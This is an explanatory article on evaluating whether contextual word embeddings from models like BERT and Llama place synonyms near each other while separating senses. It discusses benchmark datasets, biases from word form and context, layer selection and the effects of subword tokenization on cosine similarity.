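# Testing whether contextual embeddings place synonyms and paraphrases close together when the surrounding sentences differ

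## Words, senses and vectors that depend on the sentence

A language model works with numbers, so it represents each word as a vector, a list of usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is called an embedding. Older, static embeddings give each word form the same vector in every sentence. Contextual embeddings, which came into wide use from 2018 with models such as ELMo and BERT, vary between occurrences of a word because the model computes them from both the word and its surrounding text.

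If contextual embeddings track meaning, the distance between two words' vectors should reflect how much their meanings differ. The vector for "coach" should lie near the vector for "bus" in a sentence about getting to the airport, and near the vector for "trainer" in a sentence about a football team. Models pass some tests of this and fail others.

### Static embeddings

Static embeddings rest on an idea from the linguistics of the 1950s, the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never met it, but who reads of ongchoi sauteed with garlic and ongchoi over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" turn up in the same places. (It is water spinach.)

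The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count neighbouring words. Jurafsky and Martin take one snippet of text for each of four words and count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" appear within four words of that word. The counts, in that order, give "cherry" the vector (1, 0, 1), "strawberry" (0, 0, 2), "digital" (0, 1, 0) and "information" (1, 1, 0). With a real corpus and a full vocabulary, the vectors have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all zero.

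Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns short vectors instead of counting. It gives each word two randomly initialised vectors, one for the word as target and one for the word as neighbour. When it reaches "apricot jam" in a corpus, it takes the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of the target vector for "apricot" and the neighbour vector for "jam", and adjusts both vectors to raise it. It also draws a few random words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and adjusts their vectors to lower their dot products with "apricot". Words that often appear beside the same neighbours are repeatedly adjusted in the same direction, so they end up with similar vectors even if they never occur together. FastText, a later variant, also learns vectors for fragments of a word ("whe", "her" and "ere" for "where") and adds them up. It can therefore produce vectors for words absent from the training corpus,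 and words with similar spelling share part of their vectors.

All of these methods have the same trouble with a word like "coach". Training adjusts one list of numbers both when the coach is stuck in roadworks and when the coach joins an amateur team, so the result is a blend of bus and trainer that fits neither sentence well. Apidianaki's survey *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (2023) uses the standard term for this, "meaning conflation". Conflation also pulls unrelated words together. The vector for "mouse" has to lie near both "rat" and "keyboard", and in ordinary space two points that are close to a third cannot be far from each other. The earlier survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) illustrates the same effect with "computer" and "rabbit".

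The blended vector still contains information about the separate senses. Apidianaki reports work that mathematically recovered approximate sense vectors from word2vec embeddings. Other researchers clustered a word's contexts and gave the word one vector per cluster, though some early methods used the same preset number of clusters for every word, and it was often hard to tell which sense a cluster represented. Contextual models made most of these methods unnecessary.

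### How a transformer builds a vector for each occurrence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, fragments. It then looks up a starting vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector is still close to a static embedding, because the vector for "coach" is the same in every sentence apart from the position information.

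The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe what happens in each. The central operation is attention. For a given token the model computes a score against each of the other tokens it may draw on, and against the token itself. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and forms a weighted sum of the vectors. In a simplified form,

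a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j

where x_j is the vector of token j coming into the layer, α_ij is the weight of token j for token i, and a_i is the result. The real computation first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, and it runs several such attention "heads" side by side, each with its own matrices. The model adds the result to the vector the token already had. A small neural network then processes each token separately, and the model adds its output too.

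In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a layer has to give "chicken" a high weight to produce a useful vector for "it". If the last word is "wide", "road" should get the high weight instead. Because each layer adds to what was there before, the final vector combines information about the original word with information from the rest of the sentence. How much of each it should contain is a large part of the problem discussed below.

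Each layer produces a vector for every token, so a word in a sentence has as many contextual embeddings as the model has layers. The basic version of BERT, the model used in most of the older tests, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It has roughly 100 million parameters, which is very small by present standards.

Models also differ in which tokens they can use to represent a word. BERT is an encoder, so its attention covers the words on both sides. Its main training task is to predict the original tokens at 15 percent of positions, most of which are blanked out, from the words to the left and right. The GPT models are decoders trained to predict the next word, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

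A decoder computes a word's vector from only that word and the text before it, which matters a good deal when comparing word meanings. If one text begins "The coach was badly delayed by roadworks" and another "The coach was badly treated by the players", the decoder's vectors for "coach" are identical at every layer, because the texts are the same up to and including that word. An encoder can also use the later words, including "roadworks" and "players". When the word comes at the end, as in "We're going to the airport by coach", the decoder can use the rest of the sentence too. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, remark that the embeddings of gap-filling models seem to work particularly well as representations of meaning.

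There is good evidence that BERT's vectors depend on a word's sense. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) includes a plot of the vectors for "die" in many sentences, in which the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters. Jurafsky and Martin, who reprint the plot, also describe a way to identify a word's sense from such vectors. The vectors of occurrences that people have labelled with the same sense are averaged, and a new occurrence is given the sense whose average is nearest. With BERT, this procedure scored 71.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in 2019, better than any earlier system. But it only chooses among the senses of one word, so a model could do well at it even if its vectors for synonyms such as "coach" and "bus" were far apart.

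### Sense, synonym, paraphrase

A sense is one of the meanings a dictionary would list for a word form. "Mouse", for example, has one sense for the rodent and another for the device that moves a cursor. A form whose senses are unrelated is a homonym, such as "match", which can mean a sports game or a stick that lights a fire. When the senses are related, as with "newspaper" for the organisation and for the printed pages, this is called polysemy.

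Usage of "polysemy" varies, and Jurafsky and Martin apply it to any word with several senses. The border between polysemy and homonymy is not sharp either. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, gives the example of "banco", which can mean a bench or a bank in Spanish and Portuguese. The two senses share an origin, but most speakers do not know that. Garcia ignores etymology and considers whether the senses are clearly unrelated for speakers today.

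Synonyms are different words with the same sense, such as "couch" and "sofa". Paraphrases are different phrases or whole sentences with the same meaning, such as "where are they from?" and "where did they come from?". *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022) reports that people who rated this pair for a large paraphrase database gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5. The same database pairs "what's this all about?" with "what's she saying?", rated 4.2, so paraphrases in a dataset may not mean exactly the same thing.

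Full synonymy is rare between words, too. Under the strict definition, two words are synonyms only if swapping them never changes the conditions under which a sentence is true. "Water" and "H2O" may meet this definition, but "H2O" would be odd in a hiking guide, and Jurafsky and Martin doubt that any two words are absolutely identical in meaning. "Coach" and "bus" clearly do not meet it, since "coach" can also mean a trainer. A test limited to perfect synonyms would have almost no word pairs to use. "The same sense" therefore has to mean only that two words are interchangeable in the sentence at hand, as "coach" and "bus" are in "We're going to the airport by coach".

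### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of how close two vectors lie is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths means the value depends only on the vectors' directions, which is useful with counts because frequent words have longer vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

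The count vectors above for "cherry" (1, 0, 1) and "strawberry" (0, 0, 2) have a dot product of 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 2. Their lengths are √2, about 1.41, and 2, so their cosine is 2 / 2.83, or about 0.71.

On the same counts, "cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.5, which looks high for a fruit and an abstraction and is due entirely to the article "a". Using counts of "pie", "data" and "computer" over a whole corpus, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information". A cosine measures similarity in whatever the vectors record, which may not be meaning.

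### The property under test

The first half of this two-part property is that different words used in the same sense should have vectors that lie close together, even when the surrounding sentences differ. *Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) gives a good example in three sentences: an actor communicates on several "levels", a simile has two "layers" of meaning, and the mind functions on many "strata". The sentences have hardly any words in common, but the three quoted words share a sense, so their vectors should be neighbours.

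Different senses should also give vectors that lie apart, even when the sentences are nearly the same. Garcia compares "We're going to the airport by bus" with "We're going to the airport by bicycle", which differ only in the last word, but "bus" and "bicycle" have different meanings.

In many models even unrelated words have a high cosine, so no fixed threshold separates "close" from "apart", and the test has to compare cosines instead. If u and v are the vectors of two words with the same sense and w is the vector of a word with another sense, then cos(u, v) should be larger than both cos(u, w) and cos(v, w). The test is hardest when u and v come from dissimilar sentences and w comes from a sentence almost identical to one of theirs.

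A method can easily satisfy part of either half and fail at the rest. Static embeddings keep "bus" and "bicycle" the same distance apart in every sentence, but they cannot distinguish the two senses of "coach". A vector that recorded only the surrounding sentence, and nothing of the word itself, would separate those senses but make "bus" and "bicycle" identical in the airport sentence. A contextual embedding has to change with its sentence just enough to pick out the sense. Wang and Zhang raise the concern that the sensitivity to context that helps with ambiguous words may also drive synonyms apart.

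Some widely used tools assume that contextual embeddings place synonyms close together across different sentences. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) grades a machine-written text against a human reference by matching each token to the token in the other text with the highest cosine similarity, then averaging. It is meant to recognise that "consumers prefer imported cars" restates "people like foreign cars", which can only work if "imported" lies near "foreign". *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that 44 percent used BERTScore, second only to the 79 percent that used ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap. *FinNuE* (2025) shows that BERTScore can fail on financial sentences that differ in their figures. A pair whose figures were 0.44 percentage points apart scored 0.9639, while a pair 36 points apart scored higher, at 0.9764.

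## Choosing comparisons that separate meaning from wording and context

Any two occurrences can match or differ in word form, in sense and in context, which makes eight combinations. In the table, "same context" means the rest of the sentence is identical. The examples come from Garcia's sentences about the two senses of "coach".

| Form | Sense | Context | Example pair | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
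| same | same | same | "We're going to the airport by coach", twice | None: the vectors are identical |
| same | same | different | "We're going to the airport by coach" / "The coach was badly delayed by roadworks" | Shows how far a new sentence moves a vector |
| same | different | same | none | Cannot occur with a clear label |
| same | different | different | "We're going to the airport by coach" / "That man was appointed as the new coach" | Word-form bias |
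| different | same | same | "We're going to the airport by coach" / "We're going to the airport by bus" | Shows how far a new word moves a vector |
| different | same | different | "We're going to the airport by coach" / "They had to travel everywhere by bus" | Reference for both biases |
| different | different | same | "We're going to the airport by bus" / "We're going to the airport by bicycle" | Context bias |
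| different | different | different | "We're going to the airport by coach" / "They need a new trainer for the young athletes" | Baseline for words with nothing in common |

A word cannot have two clear senses in the same context, because the context has to show which sense is meant. Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019), in *CoSimLex*, discuss the sentence "We finally reached the bank". One reader may think of money and another of a river, but the model gets the same input and computes the same vector either way. The closest workable alternative is to change one word of the context, as Trott and Bergen (2021) do in *RAW-C* with "He saw a fruit bat" and "He saw a wooden bat".

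### Word-form bias and context bias

Comparing two cosine similarities can reveal word-form bias. The first is between "coach" meaning a vehicle and "coach" meaning a trainer. The second is between "coach" and "bus", used with the same meaning in two different sentences about travel. The sentences differ within each pair, so a shared sentence cannot explain the result. If the first similarity is higher, spelling has influenced the embeddings more than meaning has.

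The test for context bias replaces the cosine between the two uses of "coach" with the cosine between "bus" and "bicycle" in the airport sentence. It again compares this with the cosine between "coach" and "bus" in different sentences. The spellings now differ in both pairs, so if "bus" is closer to "bicycle" than to "coach", the surrounding sentence has affected the embeddings more than the words' meanings have.

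Testing only one kind of pair doesn't reveal either bias. If a model gives the two coaches a cosine of 0.7, their shared spelling might be the cause, but in some models almost any two words have a cosine of 0.7. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. If every pair in a dataset repeats one word, shared spelling raises all the cosines, but a cut-off fitted to the data rises too, so the bias has little effect on the score on the dataset. The same happens with context if both words in a pair always appear in the same sentence.

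There is also a less obvious problem. Different senses usually come with different surroundings, so a model can often get the right answer from the surroundings and ignore the word. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, measured how far existing datasets allow this. They trained BERT on each dataset with the full input, then with the target words blanked out, then with everything blanked out, so that it could learn only how common each label was. From the three scores they computed

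context bias = (score from context alone − score from nothing) / (score from full input − score from nothing)

A value of 1 means that seeing the target word does not improve performance. BERT's value was close to 1 on the widely used Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), which pairs two sentences containing the same word. With the target words hidden, BERT still got 65 percent of the pairs right, compared with 61 percent for people.

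One of these pairs has "a new breed of entrepreneurs" in one sentence and "the breed of tulip" in the other, and the correct label is "different senses". A person who saw the sentences with "breed" blanked out guessed that the missing word was "type" and answered "same", which is right for "type". When Liu and colleagues put "type" into the sentences, BERT still answered "different". It kept its original answer in 7 of the 11 such cases they tried. BERT had been trained on the task, so this is evidence more about what the dataset rewards than about BERT's raw cosines.

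A dataset can counter this by including pairs in which only the target word changes. *AM2iCo* (Liu, Ponti and colleagues, 2021) does this for pairs of one English text and one text in another language. In one item, "Apollo" in an English text about the Moon landings matches the Chinese word for Apollo in a text about spacecraft. A second item keeps both texts but makes "NASA" the Chinese target, which changes the answer to "different". About a quarter of the items are of this kind. On the English-Chinese part, BERT scored 66 percent from context alone and 71 percent with the full input, while people scored 69 and 87.9 percent.

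A model can also learn the opposite shortcut, predicting the label from the word without using the sentences. *XL-WiC* (Raganato, Pasini and colleagues, 2020) extended WiC to 12 more languages, and its German data allow this shortcut because, on average, 87 percent of a word's examples have the same label. Each word form therefore needs pairs with both labels.

### What the existing datasets compare

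Besides RAW-C and CoSimLex, two older datasets come up often. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context data, and *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes* (Huang, Socher and colleagues, 2012) introduced Stanford Contextual Word Similarity (SCWS).

| Dataset | Word forms | Contexts | Size | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | same | different | 7,466 pairs | same sense, yes or no |
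| SCWS | different in 88% of pairs | different | 2,003 pairs | similarity, 0 to 10 |
| CoSimLex | different | one shared passage | 340 English pairs, 247 in other languages | similarity, 0 to 10, in each of two passages |
| RAW-C | same | nearly identical | 672 pairs from 112 words | relatedness, 0 to 4 |

Each WiC pair uses the same word in two sentences, such as "bed" in "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The dataset has 5,428 training pairs, 638 development pairs and 1,400 test pairs. Static embeddings give both occurrences the same vector, so they can do no better than chance. WiC doesn't include pairs of different words, so it cannot show whether synonyms such as "coach" and "bus" are close together.

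SCWS mostly compares different words, each in its own sentence from Wikipedia. Only 241 pairs repeat the same word. One pair is the "bank" of the Des Moines River and "money" in a sentence about money laundering. The second word usually came from the first word's broader terms, narrower terms, parts, wholes or attributes in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. As a result, the pairs are often related words rather than synonyms.

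The ratings in SCWS are also noisy. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados compared each rater's ordering of the pairs with the average of the other raters and found a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Word2vec, which ignores the sentences, reached 0.65, so a model can score well on SCWS without using context. Its higher score doesn't mean that it judges similarity better than people do, because an average of ten ratings is steadier, and easier to match, than any single rater's. Armendariz and colleagues suspect that the raters also made little use of context, because the two words appeared in bold and were easy to rate without reading the rest.

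CoSimLex tries to prevent this. Raters first read a three-sentence passage with nothing highlighted and write down two words it brings to mind. They see which pair to rate only after that. Each pair appears in two passages, and its ratings can differ widely between them. "Water" and "ice" averaged 2.57 in one passage and 8.13 in the other. The difference was statistically significant for 208 of the English pairs, about 61 percent. *CoSimLex* gives 341 English pairs, while *Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages* (2021) gives the 340 in the table, along with 112 pairs in Croatian, 111 in Slovene and 24 in Finnish.

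CoSimLex fits only roughly in the table's "same context" rows. Both words appear in the same passage but at different places, so their immediate neighbours differ and each word is part of the other's context. A human expert also chose the two passages for each pair from a shortlist of those in which ELMo and BERT scored the words as most and least similar, so the passages are not a neutral sample for testing those two models.

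RAW-C has four short sentences for every word, two for each of two meanings, and in most cases only one other word changes. "Bat", for example, appears with "fruit", "furry", "wooden" and "baseball". The four sentences give six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses. A model therefore usually has to infer the sense from a single neighbouring word. However, the sentences are artificial, and like WiC, RAW-C has no synonyms.

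None of the four datasets compares synonyms in dissimilar sentences with different senses in matching sentences. Garcia's hand-written dataset does, and it has five sentences for each sense.

### Why homonyms give more reliable labels

A pair is useful only if people agree whether the senses match. WiC takes its labels from WordNet and two other dictionary-like resources. Two example sentences make a "yes" pair if they are listed under the same sense and a "no" pair if they are listed under different senses. But some WordNet senses are hard to tell apart. The verb "run" has more than 40, including "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose senses were neighbours in WordNet or belonged to the same one of 44 broad categories. People agreed with the dictionary labels 57 percent of the time on a sample of the removed pairs, barely better than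 guessing, and 80 percent of the time on the pairs that remained.

Garcia reports that human accuracy on such data reaches at most about 80 percent and attributes the low ceiling to polysemy. That figure is right for the English WiC but too low for some other sets. Accuracy is higher where the sense distinctions are clearer, which supports Garcia's explanation. In XL-WiC, human accuracy ranges from 74 percent for German, where Raganato and colleagues could not filter out close senses, to 97 percent for Farsi, where an annotator paired the sentences by hand to make the distinctions easy to see. In AM2iCo, Liu and colleagues dropped over-fine distinctions, such as "China" for the Republic of China and for the short-lived Empire of China, and filtered out words that weren't truly ambiguous. Together, these changes raised human accuracy from 76 to 94 percent for German and from 74 to 88 percent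 for Chinese.

Homonyms avoid most of these disputes. When new annotators labelled samples of Garcia's pairs, their agreement with the original labels was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Trott and Bergen's ratings, the median relatedness was 0 out of 4 for different senses of a homonym and 2 for different senses of a polysemous word, with a much wider spread for the polysemous words. The senses of "chicken" in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" are closely related, while those of "act" in "desperate act" and "magic act" are much less so, but both pairs would get the same label in a yes-or-no scheme.

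Homonyms are scarce, however. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that about 7 percent of English word forms are homonyms and as many as 84 percent are polysemous. The English part of Garcia's dataset has only 14 homonyms. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) filters existing data to find more, including 164 from a corpus with WordNet sense labels, and uses coarse groups of senses to exclude near-duplicates. Other papers write their own examples. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses pairs such as an ancient "scroll" and the instruction to "scroll" down a page, which differ in part of speech as well as sense. Homonyms are also the easy case, so a model that separates them may still miss finer distinctions in meaning.

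### Yes or no, a rating, or a ranking

Yes-or-no labels are easy to collect, and accuracy is easy to understand. But a cosine is a number, so researchers have to choose a cut-off above which it counts as "yes". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tried cut-offs in steps of 0.02 on the development pairs and kept the best. Each model needs its own cut-off, so its final score depends partly on how well that cut-off was fitted.

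Yes-or-no labels also hide doubtful cases. In *CoMeDi Shared Task* (2025), Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues asked systems to predict a label on a four-point scale instead. They call the binary task an elegant but "inadequate simplification". Their scale runs from 1 for completely unrelated meanings to 4 for identical ones, and the correct answer is the annotators' median (*Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task*, 2025). A second task was to predict how much the annotators disagreed. Most datasets treat this disagreement as noise to remove.

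Graded ratings need no cut-off, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the pairs. They also record intermediate degrees of similarity. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (Garí Soler, Apidianaki and Allauzen, 2019) uses an older set with ratings from 1 to 5, in which two uses of "paper" for a newspaper average 4.34, while "coach" the trainer and "coach" the vehicle average 1.5. However, graded ratings can require many raters; the English part of CoSimLex called for 27 per pair and passage. A similarity rating is also only indirect evidence that two words share a sense.

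CoSimLex's second scoring method partly avoids the problem of high baseline cosines. It compares the change in a pair's rating between the two passages with the change in the model's cosine, so anything that raises both cosines by the same amount cancels out. A static embedding gets no credit because its cosine for a pair is the same in both passages.

Ranking similarities within a triple tests the property most directly. A model passes if the two words with the same sense have the highest cosine. This needs no cut-off, and random vectors would pass about a third of the time. A triple can also test meaning against wording or context in a single item. For example, "bus" and "bicycle" can have the same surrounding words, while "coach", which shares its meaning with "bus", appears in a different sentence. The method needs clear-cut senses, which is another reason to prefer homonyms. It also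 counts a pass by 0.001 the same as a pass by 0.3, so the margin is worth recording too. Triples can be split into pairs afterwards, and Garcia's 3,077 triples also yield 1,950 pairs with yes-or-no labels. Turning pairs into triples is often impossible, because a dataset of separate pairs may have no suitable third word.

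## Extracting one vector per word: layers, word pieces and sentence form

To compare "coach" with "bus", a researcher needs one vector for each word, but a model computes many. BERT produces 13 for every token, including an input vector and one from each of its 12 layers. If its tokenizer splits a word into three pieces, that word has 39 vectors. Researchers can reduce these to one in several ways, and the choice can change the result of a test.

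### Which layer

Layer 0 is the starting vector, which contains no information about the surrounding words. Any later layer can supply a contextual embedding, and many studies use the last one. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does so partly to match earlier work.

The last layer is often a poor choice, perhaps because training shapes it for predicting words. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used simple linear models to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from every layer of five encoders and five decoders. The final layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the decoders, fewer than 1 percent of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. However, a linear model can use just the relevant part of a vector, while a cosine uses all of it, so the best layer for prediction may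 not be the best for comparing words by cosine.

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, averaged each word's vectors over up to 100 sentences and compared the cosines between these averages with human similarity ratings. For English BERT, the correlation was 0.51 at layer 1, 0.46 at layer 6 and 0.39 at layer 12. Averaging several lower layers worked better than any single layer.

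That result concerns what a word means in general. Telling apart two senses of "coach" depends on the context, which has more influence in the higher layers, so the best layer for one task can be wrong for the other. The best layer can differ even between tasks that use the same sentences. In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024), layer 6 of a Spanish BERT was best at predicting whether two uses of a word had the same sense, and layer 12 was best at predicting how closely related people judged the uses to be.

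The safest procedure is to choose the layer using a separate set of items, or to report results for every layer. If a researcher tries all 13 layers on the test items and reports only the highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

### Combining layers

Adding layers and averaging them give the same cosine, because dividing a vector by a number doesn't change its direction. Concatenating them, which means joining the lists of numbers end to end, gives a different one. Suppose a word has vectors u₁ and u₂ at two layers and another word has v₁ and v₂. The dot product of the sums is

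(u₁ + u₂) · (v₁ + v₂) = u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂ + u₁·v₂ + u₂·v₁

Concatenation keeps only the first two terms, which compare each layer with itself. With either method, a layer whose vectors are much longer than the others' dominates the result. Scaling each layer's vector to length 1 before combining them prevents this, and the cosine of the concatenated vectors then equals the average of the separate layers' cosines.

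### Special tokens and punctuation

BERT adds markers to the start and end of each text. Some researchers include these markers when they average a word's tokens, especially if they feed in the word alone. Vulić and colleagues found that leaving them out gave consistently better results. Punctuation can also end up among a word's tokens. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) strips the full stop from "corkscrew." before selecting the word's tokens, because otherwise the last one would be the full stop.

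### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers keep most common words whole but split some. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) reports that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate", although it left more than 83 percent of the word occurrences in one large corpus intact. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury".

When a word is split into pieces, the usual way to get one vector for it is to average the vectors of the pieces. *Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) compared this with two alternatives. One is an average weighted by each piece's share of the word's letters, so a piece with 70 percent of the letters gets a weight of 0.7. The other uses only the vector of the longest piece.

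The SPLIT-SIM dataset was built because existing datasets contain so few words that tokenizers split into pieces. BERT's tokenizer keeps both words whole in 97 percent of CoSimLex pairs and 85 percent of SCWS pairs. SPLIT-SIM has about 100,000 pairs in four groups: single-sense nouns, single-sense verbs, nouns with several senses and verbs with several senses. In each group, BERT's tokenizer splits neither word in a third of the pairs, one word in another third and both in the rest. "Accordion" and "guitar" both stay whole, while "tomfoolery" becomes "tom", "fo", "ole" and "ry", and "loafing" becomes "loaf" and "ing".

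The reference score for each pair comes from WordNet, not from people. It is Wu-Palmer similarity,

sim(a, b) = 2 d(c) / (d(a) + d(b))

where c is the most specific category that includes both senses and d is depth in WordNet's hierarchy. For words with several senses, the score is that of the most similar pair of senses. This is a rough standard. Its correlation with human ratings of nouns was between 0.55 and 0.64 on three datasets and only 0.24 on a fourth, and it was mostly lower for verbs. The differences between kinds of pair are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

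Each word's vector is an average over ten sentences. The table gives the rank correlation between BERT's cosines and the WordNet scores, using the plain average of a split word's pieces and the best layer for each kind of pair. Split words are usually rarer, and rarity alone could lower the correlations, so Garí Soler and colleagues repeated the test on words from a narrow frequency band, roughly 180 to 5,600 occurrences per billion words. Those results are in brackets.

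| Words | Pairs | Both whole | One split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 67,500 | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.41 (0.47) | 0.43 (0.44) |
| Verbs, one sense | 2,550 | 0.43 (0.53) | 0.33 (0.39) | 0.41 (0.42) |
| Nouns, several senses | 15,000 | 0.38 (0.39) | 0.38 (0.45) | 0.41 (0.41) |
| Verbs, several senses | 15,000 | 0.37 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.39) | 0.33 (0.39) |

Pairs with split words score lower in three of the four groups; the exception, nouns with several senses, is unexplained. The difference remains after controlling for frequency, but with fewer pairs it is statistically significant for BERT only for nouns with one sense. In the full data, pairs with one split word usually scored lower than pairs with two, but among words of similar frequency they often scored higher, so much of their disadvantage came from pairing a common word with a rare one.

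Plain averaging of the pieces' vectors worked best overall. Using only the longest piece lowered BERT's correlation for nouns with one sense from 0.41 to 0.28 when one word in the pair was split, and from 0.43 to 0.26 when both were. Where the tokenizer cut a word mattered more than how many pieces it produced, and BERT often did better on words in many pieces than on words in few. For pairs of split nouns with several senses, the correlation was 0.52 when the tokenizer left the words' roots intact and 0.38 when it cut through a root, as it does in "saltshaker" ("salts", "hak", "er").

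### Split words have higher cosines

Another finding from the same experiments matters more for a synonym test. Two split words tend to have a higher cosine than two whole ones, even though the WordNet scores are distributed the same way for both kinds of pair. Pairs with one split word tend to have the lowest cosines, by a smaller margin. Pairs of split words may have higher cosines because pieces from the middle or end of words occur in similar positions and so have similar vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its letters and never splits words.

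The effect is large enough to make a yes-or-no test unreliable. Garí Soler and colleagues fitted a cut-off on WiC pairs of whole words and applied it to pairs in which both words were split. BERT's cosines correctly classified only 18 of the 97 split pairs with different senses. Most of the others had cosines above the cut-off.

It also means that the best method within each kind of pair may not be the best across all kinds. When the researchers scored each kind separately, XLNet, another model in the study, did at least as well with averaging as with the longest piece. But when they pooled all the pairs of verbs with several senses, the longest piece scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.29. A likely reason is that a single piece's vector is more comparable with a whole word's vector than an average is.

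### How tokenization can decide a synonym test

A model may fail a triple because of how the tokenizer splits the words, even if it represents all three meanings well. For example, the tokenizer might keep "nonsense" whole but split its synonym "tomfoolery" and the outlier "loafing". The cosine between the synonyms then tends to be low because only one of them is split, while splitting both "tomfoolery" and "loafing" tends to raise the cosine between them.

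Other combinations also favour one result. The table assumes that cosines are highest when both words in a pair are split and lowest when only one is, as they were for BERT.

| Split words in the triple | Favours |
|---|---|
| None, or all three | Neither |
| One synonym | Failing, slightly |
| The outlier | Passing, slightly |
| Both synonyms | Passing |
| One synonym and the outlier | Failing |

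Running every target word through the tokenizer before computing any vectors shows which words it splits, so results can be reported separately for triples with and without split words. The words should have the same capital letters and preceding space as in the test sentences, because both can change how a tokenizer splits them. Suppose a model passes 68 of 100 triples, made up of 56 of the 70 with no split words and 12 of the 30 in which one synonym is split. The pass rates are then 80 and 40 percent, and the overall rate describes neither group. Word frequency could still explain some of that gap, so triples of similar frequency should be compared too.

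A stricter solution is to use only words that every model in the comparison keeps whole. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues did this for ten models in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, which left 7,300 word pairs from a dataset that had supplied 30,000 when BERT was the only contextual model. The results then apply only to fairly common words.

### Word pieces in a decoder

Averaging is harder to justify for decoders, which compute each piece's vector from only that piece and the text before it. Llama 3.1 splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew", so the vector for "c" is computed without the rest of the word, and only the vector for "crew" can draw on all three pieces. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* therefore uses the last piece's vector, although many studies of decoders still average.

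How closely the last piece's vector matches the whole word's depends on the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 normally keeps whole and compared the two vectors near the top of the network. The cosine was 0.94 for "folder", split into "fo" and "lder", but 0.51 for "food", split into "fo" and "od". Twelve models all assembled words at the last piece in a similar way, some within the first few layers and others more gradually.

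A synonym test could use the same method as a control, by artificially splitting a target word that is normally kept whole and checking whether the result changes. This may exaggerate the problem, since common words rarely appear in pieces during training, and Busigin and Pinter could not test words that are always split.

### One sentence or many

All the SPLIT-SIM vectors are averages over several sentences. Averaging gives a steadier vector and doesn't take many sentences, since Vulić and colleagues found that 100 were only slightly better than 10. The number of sentences can also affect the choice of layer. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) cites earlier work in which later layers did better when there were many sentences to average.

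Averaging a word's vectors over random sentences removes the effect of context, which the test is meant to measure. The average for "coach" blends the vehicle and trainer senses, as a static embedding does. A test of synonyms in context should take each vector from one sentence, compute the cosines, and then average the scores. Any vectors it does average should come from sentences that use the word in the same sense.

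Similarity also depends on the word's form. In WiC, BERT's average cosine similarity was 0.62 for two occurrences of the same form and 0.54 for different forms, such as "carry" and "carries", when neither was split into word pieces. Garí Soler and colleagues tried replacing each target word with its dictionary form. This helped when only one of the two forms was split, but had no consistent effect otherwise.

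### Sentences for decoders

A decoder can't use later words, so two sentences that both begin "The coach was badly" give "coach" identical vectors, with a cosine of 1. If "bus" from a third sentence is added to make a triple, no decoder can pass the test, because "bus" can't be closer to either "coach" than the two are to each other. We would learn nothing from this failure about how the model represents the two senses. The words that settle the sense have to come before the target, as in RAW-C's "He saw a fruit bat".

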